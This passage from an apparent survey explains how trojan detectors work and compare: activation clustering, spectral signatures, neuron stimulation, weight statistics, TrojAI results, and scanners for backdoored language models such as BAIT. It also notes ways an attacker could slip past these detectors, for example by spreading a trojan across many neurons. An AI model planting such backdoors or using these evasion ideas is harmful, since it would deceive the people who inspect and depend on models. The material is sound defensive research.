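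Jacobians are plain gradients, which miss the effect of a feature wherever the output is flat, as in the ReLU example. Using many situations reduces this risk, since the output is unlikely to be flat in all of them. Reese and colleagues say that the high score on the first set required enough situations from long episodes, and suggest using trigger inversion to find situations where the agent is close to failing.

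Reese and colleagues warn that attribution methods may not work for object detection, because triggers there usually don't produce clear anomalies in the attributions. An object-detection model also gives many boxes and labels for each picture, so there is no single output to explain.

They report no AUC for input attributions on such models, but a related method gives some indication. SRI computed gradients with respect to the models' weights on triggered inputs and trained a classifier on the distributions of those gradients. The AUC was 0.91 for PDF malware detectors and 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers, but only 0.51 for object detection. Reese and colleagues suggest that the inputs may have failed to set off the trojans, or that the triggers were too varied to leave a consistent trace. SRI's classifier reached an AUC of 0.76 when it used counts of how often the models mistook each type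 of object for each other type on triggered inputs. If both tests used the same inputs, those inputs did contain evidence of the trojans that the gradients failed to capture.

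## How do detectors that read activations work, and what do they assume?

An inspector can also look directly at a model's activations. But clean inputs don't set off the trojan, so the neurons behind it may do nothing unusual. The detectors in this section differ mainly in how they get activations that reveal the trojan without knowing the trigger. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), inspecting activations works well if the inspector has white-box access and the trojan shows up in the activations as a distinct cluster, a few responsive neurons or a clear direction.

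### Using the poisoned training data

Someone who trains a model on data from an untrusted source already has the triggered inputs, but doesn't know which ones they are. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a method for this situation. A trojaned model may put a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker in the same class, but for different reasons. The first has the features of a speed limit sign, and the second has those of a stop sign plus the trigger. Activation clustering looks for this difference in four steps:

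1. Train the model on the untrusted data and record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training input.
2. Take one class at a time and compress each input's activations to ten numbers.
3. Split the inputs into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues compared three ways of deciding whether a class contains poisoned images. One is to look for an unusually small cluster, but some clean classes split 70/30, as a class with 30% poisoned images might. Another is to compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, but the score for a class of warning signs was 0.09 both with and without poisoned images.

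The most reliable way to tell whether a suspicious cluster was poisoned was to retrain the model without it, then classify the removed inputs with the new model. The score is the number of inputs that get their original label, divided by the number that get the most common other label. For example, if 500 removed images were originally labelled "speed limit" and the new model classifies 5 as "speed limit" and 450 as "stop", the score is 5/450, or about 0.01. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5.

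With 10% of the data poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits into clean and poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. These trojans were all trained in with mislabelled examples and simple triggers. Natural vulnerabilities are harder to detect because the model has never learned them as a separate task. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained inputs exploiting these vulnerabilities.

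Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. Let rᵢ be the activations of training image i in a late layer, r̄ their average over the class, and v the direction in which the class varies most. Each image gets an outlier score:

τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄)·v)²

The defender sets an upper limit ε on the share of poisoned images, removes the highest-scoring fraction 1.5ε of images from every class, and retrains. If ε is 5%, a class of 5,000 images loses 375. The method cleans the data but doesn't decide whether anyone poisoned it, since it removes images from clean classes too.

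The method needs v to point towards the poisoned images. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the poisoned and clean images, and let σ² be the most that either group varies in any direction. Mixing the groups adds variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² along Δ, which must stand out from the ordinary variance. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups, apart from a small share of each, if

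|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If 5% of the images are poisoned, a distance of 11σ is enough. If only 1% are, the guarantee requires more than 24σ, although the method may work at smaller distances.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues planted triggers as small as one pixel, using 250 or 500 mislabelled images. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main tests. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. More poisoned images tended to remain when the first model had learned the trojan less well, so weak trojans are a problem for this method too. It worked on activations from several late layers, but not on raw pixels.

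*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls the assumption behind both methods latent separability, and notes that an attacker who knows about it can design an attack to violate it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) says that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 may be too subtle to separate the two groups, though Tran and colleagues removed most such images. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested. Researchers are still adapting the method, for example to models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

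### Following the active paths

The method in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) also needs data that contains the trigger, but it can show which input features make it up. The method relies on a ReLU network being a linear function for any single input, because each neuron either passes its value on or is off. Gradient-times-input therefore measures how much each feature contributes.

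An active path is a chain of weights that leads from a feature to the output through neurons that are on. Høyheim and colleagues assume that a trigger uses particular paths, so its features would contribute about the same amount to the output for every triggered input. They cluster the inputs by their features' contributions, compare each cluster with the largest one, and have a person examine the features that differ most.

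Høyheim and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies records of internet traffic as harmless or malicious using 121 features. The trigger was a value of 66 for one feature, the maximum "time to live" of the data packets, and they put it in 1% of the records. The model's accuracy on malicious traffic was 91% without the trigger and 5% with it. Clustering produced a separate group of 3,233 records, all with the value 66, and left only three such records in the main cluster. When they removed the weights on the trigger's paths, accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose to 91%.

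With a trigger made of two features, 430 of the 3,573 clustered records with the trigger fell in the main cluster, so the method may work less well as triggers become more complex. The first test was fairly easy because the feature only took values from 62 to 64 in the original data, so an analyst who listed its values would have noticed the 66s without examining the network. Høyheim and colleagues did not compare their method with other detectors, and they say it cannot distinguish a trojan from strong overfitting.

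### Stimulating the neurons directly

A buyer who has the weights but not the training data can set the neurons' values directly. *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) runs a clean image through the model, then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer fixed. It treats the neuron as suspicious if some activation value makes the same class score highest on images of every other class. One image per class can be enough, because a trojan that works on any input should work on whichever image is chosen. The attribution-based detector by Sikka and colleagues instead excites progressively more neurons, in order of attribution.

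ABS ranks neurons by how consistently they favour a single class. Suppose raising a neuron's activation can increase the "speed limit" score by 9, 7 and 8 on three images of other classes, and the "yield" score by 2, 8 and 1. ABS takes the smallest increase for each class, 7 and 1, and ranks the neuron by the difference, 7 − 1 = 6. For a neuron that increases several classes' scores equally, the difference is near zero.

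A high score is not enough to show that the model is trojaned, because the necessary activation may be one that no real input can produce. In a trojaned digit model, two neurons looked equally suspicious. But no input raised the first above 1.8, which was too low to have any effect, while triggered images raised the second to 10.4. ABS therefore uses trigger inversion to confirm its suspicion. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, it searches for a mask m and pattern that minimise

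w₁·(change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂·(activation of the suspicious neuron) + w₃·|m|

Another term keeps the altered image similar to the original. For triggers that are filters, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a simple transformation of the whole image. ABS then tests the trigger it found on other clean images and treats a high success rate as evidence of a trojan.

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models. In trojaned classifiers, the triggers it found worked on at least 90% of images on average for every combination of dataset, architecture and trigger. The lowest rate was 77%, for an object-detection model, compared with 5% for the clean version. Clean CIFAR-10 models were harder to tell from trojaned ones, because in some of them ABS found patterns that worked on 80% of images, including patterns that resembled deer antlers.

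Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public website. In one model that estimates people's ages, ABS found a pattern that put 88% of test images in the 25-to-32 age group. The highest rate for the other 14 age models was 57%. They called the model suspicious, "or at least faulty", because they could not establish whether anyone had tampered with it.

ABS assumes that exciting one neuron is enough to reveal the trojan. When Liu, Lee and colleagues trained models to spread the trojan over more neurons, ABS still detected it but had to examine 40 candidates instead of 10. Testing groups of neurons would take far longer, because there are so many possible combinations.

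*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that feeds random activations into the model's head instead of testing neurons one by one. The head is the last layer or layers, which turn features into class scores. If the scores favour one class abnormally often or strongly, HTell reports that class as the target. It needs no images or gradients.

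HTell assumes that planting a trojan enlarges or distorts the region of activations that the head assigns to the target class. In a head with one layer, the score of class i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the vector of activations. If each activation is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a class's average score is its bias plus half the sum of its weights. A trojan that increases 20 of the target's weights by 0.5 each would therefore raise the target's average score by 5. But if the earlier layers gave triggered images activations similar to those of ordinary images in the target class, the head might not need to change, and HTell could miss the trojan.

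Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 trojaned models and over 700 clean ones. It caught 99.0% of the trojaned models, wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones and took about 13 milliseconds per model. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 models on a marketplace were trojaned, HTell would catch nearly all of them and wrongly flag about 21 clean ones.

### Altering clean images

The detector in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes many copies of each clean image and resets one randomly chosen pixel value in each copy. It then measures the correlation ρ between the activations of every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers, and uses 1 − ρ as the distance between them.

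The detector gradually raises a distance threshold and links every pair of neurons within it. Separate groups merge, and loops appear and later fill in. Suppose four neurons form a ring in which neighbours are 0.2 apart and opposite neurons 0.7 apart. A loop appears at a threshold of 0.2 and disappears at 0.7, when links across the ring fill it in, so its persistence is 0.5. The detector summarises the groups and loops in twelve numbers and passes these to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or trojaned.

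Zheng and colleagues got the idea from an experiment on 70 clean and 70 trojaned digit models, whose inputs included triggered images. In the trojaned models, groups merged at smaller distances and the most persistent loop lasted longer. This loop often contained a link between a neuron near the input and one near the output, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as the trojan's shortcut. However, only about 10 of the 70 trojaned models had markedly long links.

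The TrojAI final report describes the method as finding loops on triggered inputs. This experiment did use triggered inputs, but the detector uses randomly altered clean images. With those images, the average merging distance and the persistence of loops still differed between clean and trojaned models. It is unclear why, since changing one pixel of a clean image is unlikely to set off a trojan. The classifier may be detecting a different side effect of the trojan's training. Zheng and colleagues prove two theorems about loops, but neither shows that altered clean images reveal the shortcut. The first uses one small pair of networks, built for the purpose, to show that a clean and a trojaned network can have different loops. The second shows that measured loops approach their true values as the number of inputs grows.

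The detector's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on four sets of 120 or 140 models. On one of these sets, the full method reached 0.97 and a classifier that used the correlations without the loops reached 0.81, so the loops seem to add information. But each test set had fewer than 30 models. On Round 1 of TrojAI, the AUC was 0.87 for ResNets and 0.69 for DenseNets.

### Which detectors still search for an attack?

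Of the detectors in this section, only ABS uses an adversarial search. Stimulating the neurons tells it where to search, but the result depends on whether it finds a trigger, so ABS inherits many of the assumptions of trigger inversion. Liu, Lee and colleagues describe it as insensitive to the trigger's size, but their own results on CIFAR-10 depend on the largest mask they allow. The table gives the success rate of the triggers that ABS found:

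| Size of the real trigger | Mask limited to 6% of the image | Mask limited to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 14% | 33% | 100% |
| 19% | 58% | 100% |
| 25% | 40% | 100% |

A larger limit solves this problem but causes more false alarms, as it did in Round 2 of TrojAI. ABS also has trouble with source-specific trojans. It found nine of the ten in a CIFAR-10 model, but it also found a pattern in a clean model that worked on every test image from one class.

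TrojanNet Detector and FeatureRE also read activations, but those activations come from images that an optimiser has altered. If the optimiser doesn't find the trojan, the activations contain little evidence of it.

Detectors that don't search for a trigger can avoid assumptions about its size and form. The trojans in Zheng and colleagues' four sets were source-specific, a kind that trigger inversion often misses. HTell's tests included warped, sample-specific and clean-label triggers. The topological detector still needs labelled models, and its lower AUC on DenseNets suggests its performance depends on the architecture.

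## Which approach does better on the same models?

Groups that develop detectors usually test them on their own models, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2020, Sikka and colleagues published the most direct comparison of adversarial susceptibility with attributions. They ran four detectors on Triggered-MNIST, a set of 810 digit classifiers, and on the released models from the first three TrojAI rounds. They discarded any trojaned digit classifier whose trigger worked less than 90% of the time, so Triggered-MNIST contains no weak trojans.

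They tested Cassandra, Neural Cleanse, their own attribution-based detector and ULP (universal litmus patterns), the trained detector that learns its own input patterns. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AUC over five random splits.

| Detector | Triggered-MNIST | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
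| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| ULP | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | – | – |
| Attributions (integrated gradients) | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

ULP has no results for Rounds 2 and 3 because it was too slow to train. It has to load a different model onto the graphics processor at every training step.

Cassandra came first on the digits and was within 0.01 of the attribution detector on Rounds 1 and 3. Without Round 2, both detectors have an average AUC of 0.853. Including it puts the attribution detector four percentage points ahead. In the 2023 version, Sikka and colleagues claim a lead of 5.8 points over detectors based on adversarial attacks and 23.5% over trigger reconstruction.

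### Why did Cassandra do so badly on Round 2?

Sikka and colleagues say that Cassandra's universal attack could not find the trojan's shortcut in Round 2, where the models had 23 architectures and two kinds of trigger. But Cassandra's AUC was 0.71 in Round 3, which had the same architectures and triggers, so these two changes cannot fully explain the failure.

The number of source classes is a more likely cause. In their version of Cassandra, the attack searches for one pattern that changes the model's answer on at least 75% of images. Every trojan in Round 1 was all-to-one in a model with five classes, so the trigger alone changes the answer on four of the five classes, or 80% of the images, which is enough to meet the attack's goal. In Round 2, a trojan with one source class affects at most 20% of the images. The attack has to change the answer on most images in some other way, so the pattern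 it finds may have little to do with the trojan.

This supports the claim that the attack missed the shortcut, though for a different reason. It would also explain why the attribution detector, which was far weaker on source-specific trojans, did worse on Round 2. Breaking down Cassandra's results by the number of source classes would have tested this explanation, but Sikka and colleagues did not do so.

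Cassandra also had fewer examples of each architecture to learn from in Round 2. It trains a classifier on images of perturbations, which may look different for each architecture. With 80% of the models used for training, it had about 267 models per architecture in Round 1 and about 38 in Round 2.

Neither explanation accounts for the improvement in Round 3, which had the same mix of source classes and about as many models per architecture. Adversarial training might explain it, if it removed natural vulnerabilities that had made patterns easy for the universal attack to find in clean models.

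The 0.59 figure is also imprecise. Its standard deviation was about three times that of the attribution detector, and each test set had only about 110 models. The attribution detector was probably better on Round 2, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

### The score depends on who runs the detector

Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.50 on Round 1 in this comparison, which is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues had reported 74.0% accuracy for it on the same 1,000 models.

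Accuracy and AUC are usually different measures, but here they are directly comparable. Sikka and colleagues gave each model a score of 1 if Neural Cleanse flagged it and 0 if not. With only two possible scores,

AUC = (share of trojaned models caught + share of clean models passed) / 2

A detector that catches 60% of the trojaned models and passes 80% of the clean ones has an AUC of 0.70, and its accuracy is also 70% when half the models are trojaned. The two runs of Neural Cleanse therefore differ by 24 percentage points, far more than Cassandra and the attribution detector differ on any round.

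The difference probably comes from the settings. Sikka and colleagues ran the original code and used a validation set to choose the required success rate, the learning rate and the weight on the mask's size. They also tried the anomaly index as a score, which did not help. Zhang and colleagues say they had trouble finding a good threshold for the index. The outlier test is so weak with five classes that small changes in the norms or the threshold can change many verdicts.

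A third group, Liu and colleagues, got a different result when they tested Neural Cleanse on Round 2 for their Ex-Ray paper. It caught 65% of the trojaned models and passed 40% of the clean ones, for an average of 0.53, compared with 0.63 in the test by Sikka and colleagues. All three groups were using Neural Cleanse as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little reason to spend long tuning it.

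Cassandra may also have been at a disadvantage, because its code was not public and Sikka and colleagues wrote their own version. They replaced DeepFool with a faster attack, limited the perturbation by its L1 norm, and used one type of perturbation instead of two. They report that the L1 attack worked better than the original's L∞ attack. Even so, Zhang and colleagues reported 92.0% accuracy for the original on Round 1, and a detector that accurate would normally have an AUC of at least 0.92, higher than the new version's 0.88.

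Results on hidden models also suggest that the original Cassandra was a strong detector for its time. In June 2020 it led the public leaderboard for Round 0 with an AUC of 0.983, while the next best team had 0.958. On the hidden models of Round 1, an entry called Cassandra-XF had a cross-entropy of 0.343, compared with 0.303 for the best single entry and 0.69 for answering 0.5 for every model.

ULP is the exception, since different groups report similar results for it. Shen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.59 on the hidden models of Round 1, close to the 0.55 in the table.

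### Later results from trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse is a poor representative of trigger inversion. The TrojAI final report, published by Reese and colleagues in 2026, lists much better results for later inversion methods from three teams led by Purdue University, SRI International and Indiana University. The results below are from Rounds 2 (August 2020), 3 (December 2020) and 4 (February 2021). The last two columns repeat AUCs from the 2020 comparison.

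| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana | Attributions (2020) | Cassandra, re-run (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 0.91 | – | – | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 2 (August 2020) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 | – | – |

Purdue's detectors did about as well on Round 2 as on Round 1, so it was possible to handle the changes that hurt Cassandra and the attribution detector so much. SRI's entries also did far better on Rounds 2 and 3 than the attribution detector developed at SRI. The report lists those entries as trigger inversion but does not specify which method produced each score.

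Sikka and colleagues tested on a tenth of the released models at a time, while the teams were scored on the competition's hidden models. The same process produced both sets of models, so they should be about equally difficult. The teams had the advantage of being able to submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and see how it scored, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.16 on Round 2 and 0.20 on Round 3.

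Indiana's results show that trigger inversion does not guarantee a good score. On Round 2, its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what it would have got by answering 0.5 for every model, so some of its wrong answers must have been very confident. On each round, the gap between Purdue and Indiana is larger than the gap between Purdue and the attribution detector.

### Did the teams need to know the kinds of trigger?

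The teams knew that every trigger in Rounds 2 to 4 was either a polygon or an Instagram filter, and they could study hundreds of examples of each. Sikka and colleagues count only five different filters. Purdue's researchers used this knowledge to set K-Arm's mask-size threshold on labelled TrojAI models and to make ABS search for polygons and filters separately.

K-Arm was much less reliable on other models, and in the UNICORN tests it did no better than guessing on filter triggers. The scores of about 0.9 therefore measure how well inversion works when the inspector knows the possible triggers. None of these rounds contained a warp or a sample-specific trigger, so the scores don't measure how well inversion would find one.

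Reese and colleagues mention the same effect in a method that rejects suspicious inputs while a model is running. The method, from the defence contractor Peraton, became more accurate when its designers assumed a particular kind of trigger, such as a filter.

In a later round, Round 11 in September 2022, teams had trouble even with familiar triggers. The evaluators analysed 96 submissions from six teams and found that accuracy on trojaned models fell by more than 20% when the models had no filter triggers. Sikka and colleagues found the opposite with their own detector, which did worse on filters than on polygons, so neither kind of trigger is harder for every detector.

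The evaluators found other weaknesses in the same submissions. Average accuracy was 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on models with more. Indiana's entries classified 95% of ResNet50 models correctly, but only 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNets. A detector's average accuracy over a round can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular model.

### Overfitting

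The evaluators checked detectors for overfitting, where a detector memorises the competition's released models and does worse on hidden ones, and for over-specialisation, where it works on its own round but not on similar rounds.

Some submissions overfitted to the released models. On Round 4, three of Purdue's early submissions did very well on the released models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, and was its first to reach the competition's target. Scores on the main test set were not much better than those on a second hidden set, so the teams do not seem to have learned the test models through repeated submissions.

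Over-specialisation was a bigger problem. The evaluators ran detectors submitted to Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on all three rounds. Purdue's Round 2 entries did poorly on Round 4, and SRI's Round 4 entries did well on that round but not on Rounds 2 and 3. Purdue improved over time, and some of its Round 4 entries also did well on Round 2 and fairly well on Round 3.

These detectors failed even though all three rounds used the same kinds of trigger, polygons and filters. Some of the failures may come from badly scaled probabilities rather than wrong rankings of the models, because the evaluators measured cross-entropy. Badly scaled probabilities would still be a problem for a buyer, who needs a threshold that works.

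### Combining detectors

If detectors make different mistakes, combining them should work better than using any one alone. The evaluators tested this with detectors whose cross-entropy on the test models was below 0.44. They combined the outputs with LASSO, a weighted sum that can drop unhelpful detectors, and separately with a support vector machine (SVM). The table shows the cross-entropy on the second hidden set, where lower is better.

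| Round | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |

Both combinations beat every individual detector on Rounds 3 and 4. On Round 2, LASSO did worse than answering 0.5 for every model. The comparison slightly favours the individual detectors, because the table shows whichever one did best on these models.

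The correlation between the detectors' outputs may explain the difference. Of the four rounds, Round 2 had the highest average correlation between two detectors (0.86) and Round 3 had the lowest (0.71). Combining detectors that make the same mistakes adds little, and the combination can overfit to small differences between them.

A second group of evaluators used random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. On Round 3, a forest that used 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, and one that used only five of those detectors had 0.149. Forests limited to one team's detectors did worse, with cross-entropies between 0.233 and 0.380. Detectors from different teams therefore complemented each other, but the evaluators identify the teams only by letter, so we can't tell whether the gain came from mixing different approaches.

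A buyer would find it hard to combine detectors this way, because the evaluators trained each combination on detector outputs for hundreds of models known to be clean or trojaned. The buyer would also have to run several detectors on the suspect model.

### Reading the weights alone

Weight analysis is the main rival to trigger inversion in the TrojAI report. It needs no images and never runs the model. The version from ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley, has three steps:

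1. Compute statistics of the weights in each layer or channel, such as the mean, the spread and the largest value.
2. Arrange the weights of a layer as a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer can amplify a signal in different directions.
3. Give these numbers to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or trojaned.

One of the statistics is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. If a layer has singular values of 3, 2, 2 and 1, its stable rank is 18/9 = 2. If a trojan adds one strong direction and raises the largest value to 6, the stable rank falls to 45/36 = 1.25.

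An attacker cannot change these statistics by shuffling the neurons within a layer, because shuffling reorders the weights without changing their mean or singular values.

In the object-detection round of February 2023, ICSI's weight analysis had an AUC of 0.75, while Purdue's inversion method, ODSCAN, had 0.93. Weight analysis did much better on small networks, with an AUC of 0.99 in two of the three malware rounds. It took about ten minutes for all the models in the first of these rounds, but 34 hours for the object-detection round, because it had to compute singular values for so many matrices.

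Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis became less accurate as models got larger, even with the same data and kind of trigger. The cause may be that a large network has spare capacity, so an attacker can spread the trojan over many small changes to the weights. The evidence for this is limited, because larger models also give the classifier more numbers to learn from, so it needs more training examples.

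Which approach does better also depends on how the seller made the model. If the seller fine-tuned a public model, an inspector can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, which makes them harder to compare. Reese and colleagues say inversion works better on models trained from scratch. They call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially once the models became larger.

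### The approaches side by side

The table lists each approach's requirements and known weaknesses. The times come from different computers and models, so they are only a rough guide.

| Approach | What the inspector needs | Main assumption | Cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse, K-Arm) | Weights and clean images | The trigger is small and has a form the search can reproduce | K-Arm: 2 to 6 minutes per TrojAI model; Neural Cleanse: hours with many classes | Large patches, warps, natural vulnerabilities |
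| Universal perturbations (Cassandra) | Weights, clean images and labelled models | A trojan changes the perturbations that fool the model | 5 to 9 minutes per model after training | Unfamiliar architectures, Round 2 of TrojAI |
| Transferred attacks (Attack To Defend) | About 200 queries and a set of clean, labelled images | Trojaned models are more fragile than clean ones | 13 minutes to prepare, then seconds per model | Less accurate when the clean images are not from the training data |
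| Attributions (Sikka and colleagues) | Weights, clean images and labelled models | A few neurons carry the trojan and also respond to clean images | One series of accuracy tests per class | Source-specific trojans, filters |
| Neuron stimulation (ABS) | Weights and at least one clean image per class | Exciting one neuron can reveal the trojan | A trigger search for each suspicious neuron | Natural vulnerabilities, triggers larger than the mask limit |
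| Random activations (HTell) | Weights | The trojan distorts the last layers | 13 milliseconds per model | Wrongly flags about 2% of clean models |
| Weight statistics (ICSI) | Weights and labelled models | The trojan leaves a statistical trace in the weights | From ten minutes to 34 hours for a whole round | Large models, object detection |

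## Does the test carry over to language models?

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An optimiser can build an image trigger in small steps, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter, but it cannot do this with text because one token cannot be changed gradually into another. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are also more than 3 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three tokens.

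Open-ended output is a bigger problem. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class in turn, but a model that writes text has no list of classes, and the attacker can plant any response. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a seven-token response from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹.

Clean language models also misbehave in response to some prompts. A jailbreak prompt makes a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, and it works without a trojan. Reese and colleagues write that different models tend to share jailbreaks, while each trojaned model has its own trigger. An inspector who has only one model cannot check whether a prompt also works on others, so finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave is weak evidence of a trojan.

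The closest counterpart to a susceptibility test is *ICLScan* (2025), which measures how easily a model picks up a second, temporary trojan. The inspector writes a dummy trojan into the prompt, and a trojaned model should be more likely to follow it than a clean one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) tested this method on 36 trojaned models. It detected only 13 of them, and none unless it was given the exact response the attacker had planted.

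### Trigger search in text classifiers

A text classifier, such as one that labels reviews as positive or negative, still has only a few classes. Researchers at Purdue University built two detectors for such models, PICCOLO and DBS (both 2022), which let the optimiser work with mixtures of words.

PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and represents it as a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The optimiser adjusts these probabilities to make the classifier give wrong answers, and the words that end up with high probabilities become suspected trigger words. A real trigger may contain several words, so a single suspected word may not work well by itself. PICCOLO therefore tests whether the classifier's decision depends unusually strongly on whether a suspected word is present, rather than requiring a high success rate.

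DBS also mixes tokens, giving token i the weight

wᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σ exp(uⱼ/T)

The optimiser adjusts the numbers u, and the temperature T controls how evenly the weights spread. For two tokens with u equal to 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 0.2. A high temperature makes the search easier but can produce a blend that matches no real token. At a low temperature, the search has to settle on one token and often gets stuck on a poor choice. DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

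PICCOLO's AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models from three TrojAI text rounds and two newer attacks. The table shows the AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in the TrojAI text rounds.

| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (March 2021) | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment (April 2021) | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Named entities (May 2021) | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Question answering (September 2021) | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
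| Summary round (January 2022) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Language models (April 2024) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Purdue scored about as high on text classifiers as on images, so trigger search worked even though words are discrete. The models in the last row generate text, and the winning detectors in that round did not search for a trigger in this way.

### Searching for the planted response

Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to adapt trigger search to models that write text. Their version looks for a trigger that makes the model begin its answer to every prompt with the same token, then repeats the search for each further token. They tried four optimisers on a LLaMA2-7B model with a known trojan, but none found the trigger. After 1,000 steps the loss was still about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and response.

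The detector BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so a model trained to write a fixed response after a trigger also learns to predict each token of that response from the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 training answers contain the planted response, and its first three words appear in only 10 other answers. The fourth word then follows those three about 99% of the time, so the model may continue the response even when the prompt contains no trigger.

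Shen, Cheng and colleagues prove a lower bound for this effect. Let α be the average probability that the model gives to the whole planted response, which is m tokens long, when the trigger is present. In realistic settings, the bound on the probability of token t, given the earlier ones, is close to

α^((t + 1)/m)

If α is 0.8 and m is 10, every token after the first has a probability of at least 0.78. The bound is this high because the proof treats the planted words as very rare in ordinary answers. Real responses often start with common words, so the actual probability can be lower. Zihan Wang, Rui Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect they call "sequence lock", in which a trojaned model writes its planted text with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

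BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the response:

1. Add the token to 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's predictions for the next token over the prompts.
3. Add the most likely token and repeat.
4. Score the sequence by the average probability of its tokens.

After an ordinary first token, the continuation depends on the prompt and the score is low. BAIT flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

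An average over 20 prompts can be misleading. One planted response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple version of the search chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the average probability of "have" was 0.68. BAIT therefore considers several tokens and looks one step ahead when the prediction is moderately uncertain, and abandons the sequence when it is very uncertain.

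BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with six kinds of attack, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-search methods. BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so Shen, Cheng and colleagues could include three OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through the company's online service. They adapted the competing methods themselves and may have tuned them poorly, but the failed searches on LLaMA2-7B suggest that this was not the only problem.

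BAIT makes no assumption about the trigger's size or form, but it assumes that the planted response is nearly the same every time. A trojan that makes a model condescending, or makes it write insecure code, has no single sequence for BAIT to find. For code models, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities. An attacker might also weaken BAIT by training the model on clean answers that begin like the planted response but continue differently.

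### Separating triggers from ordinary words

Natural vulnerability also affects trigger search in text, where some words can change a clean model's output because of their ordinary meaning. For example, adding "magnificent" to a negative review may make the model call it positive. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding such words from the search, but an inspector rarely has a complete list of them.

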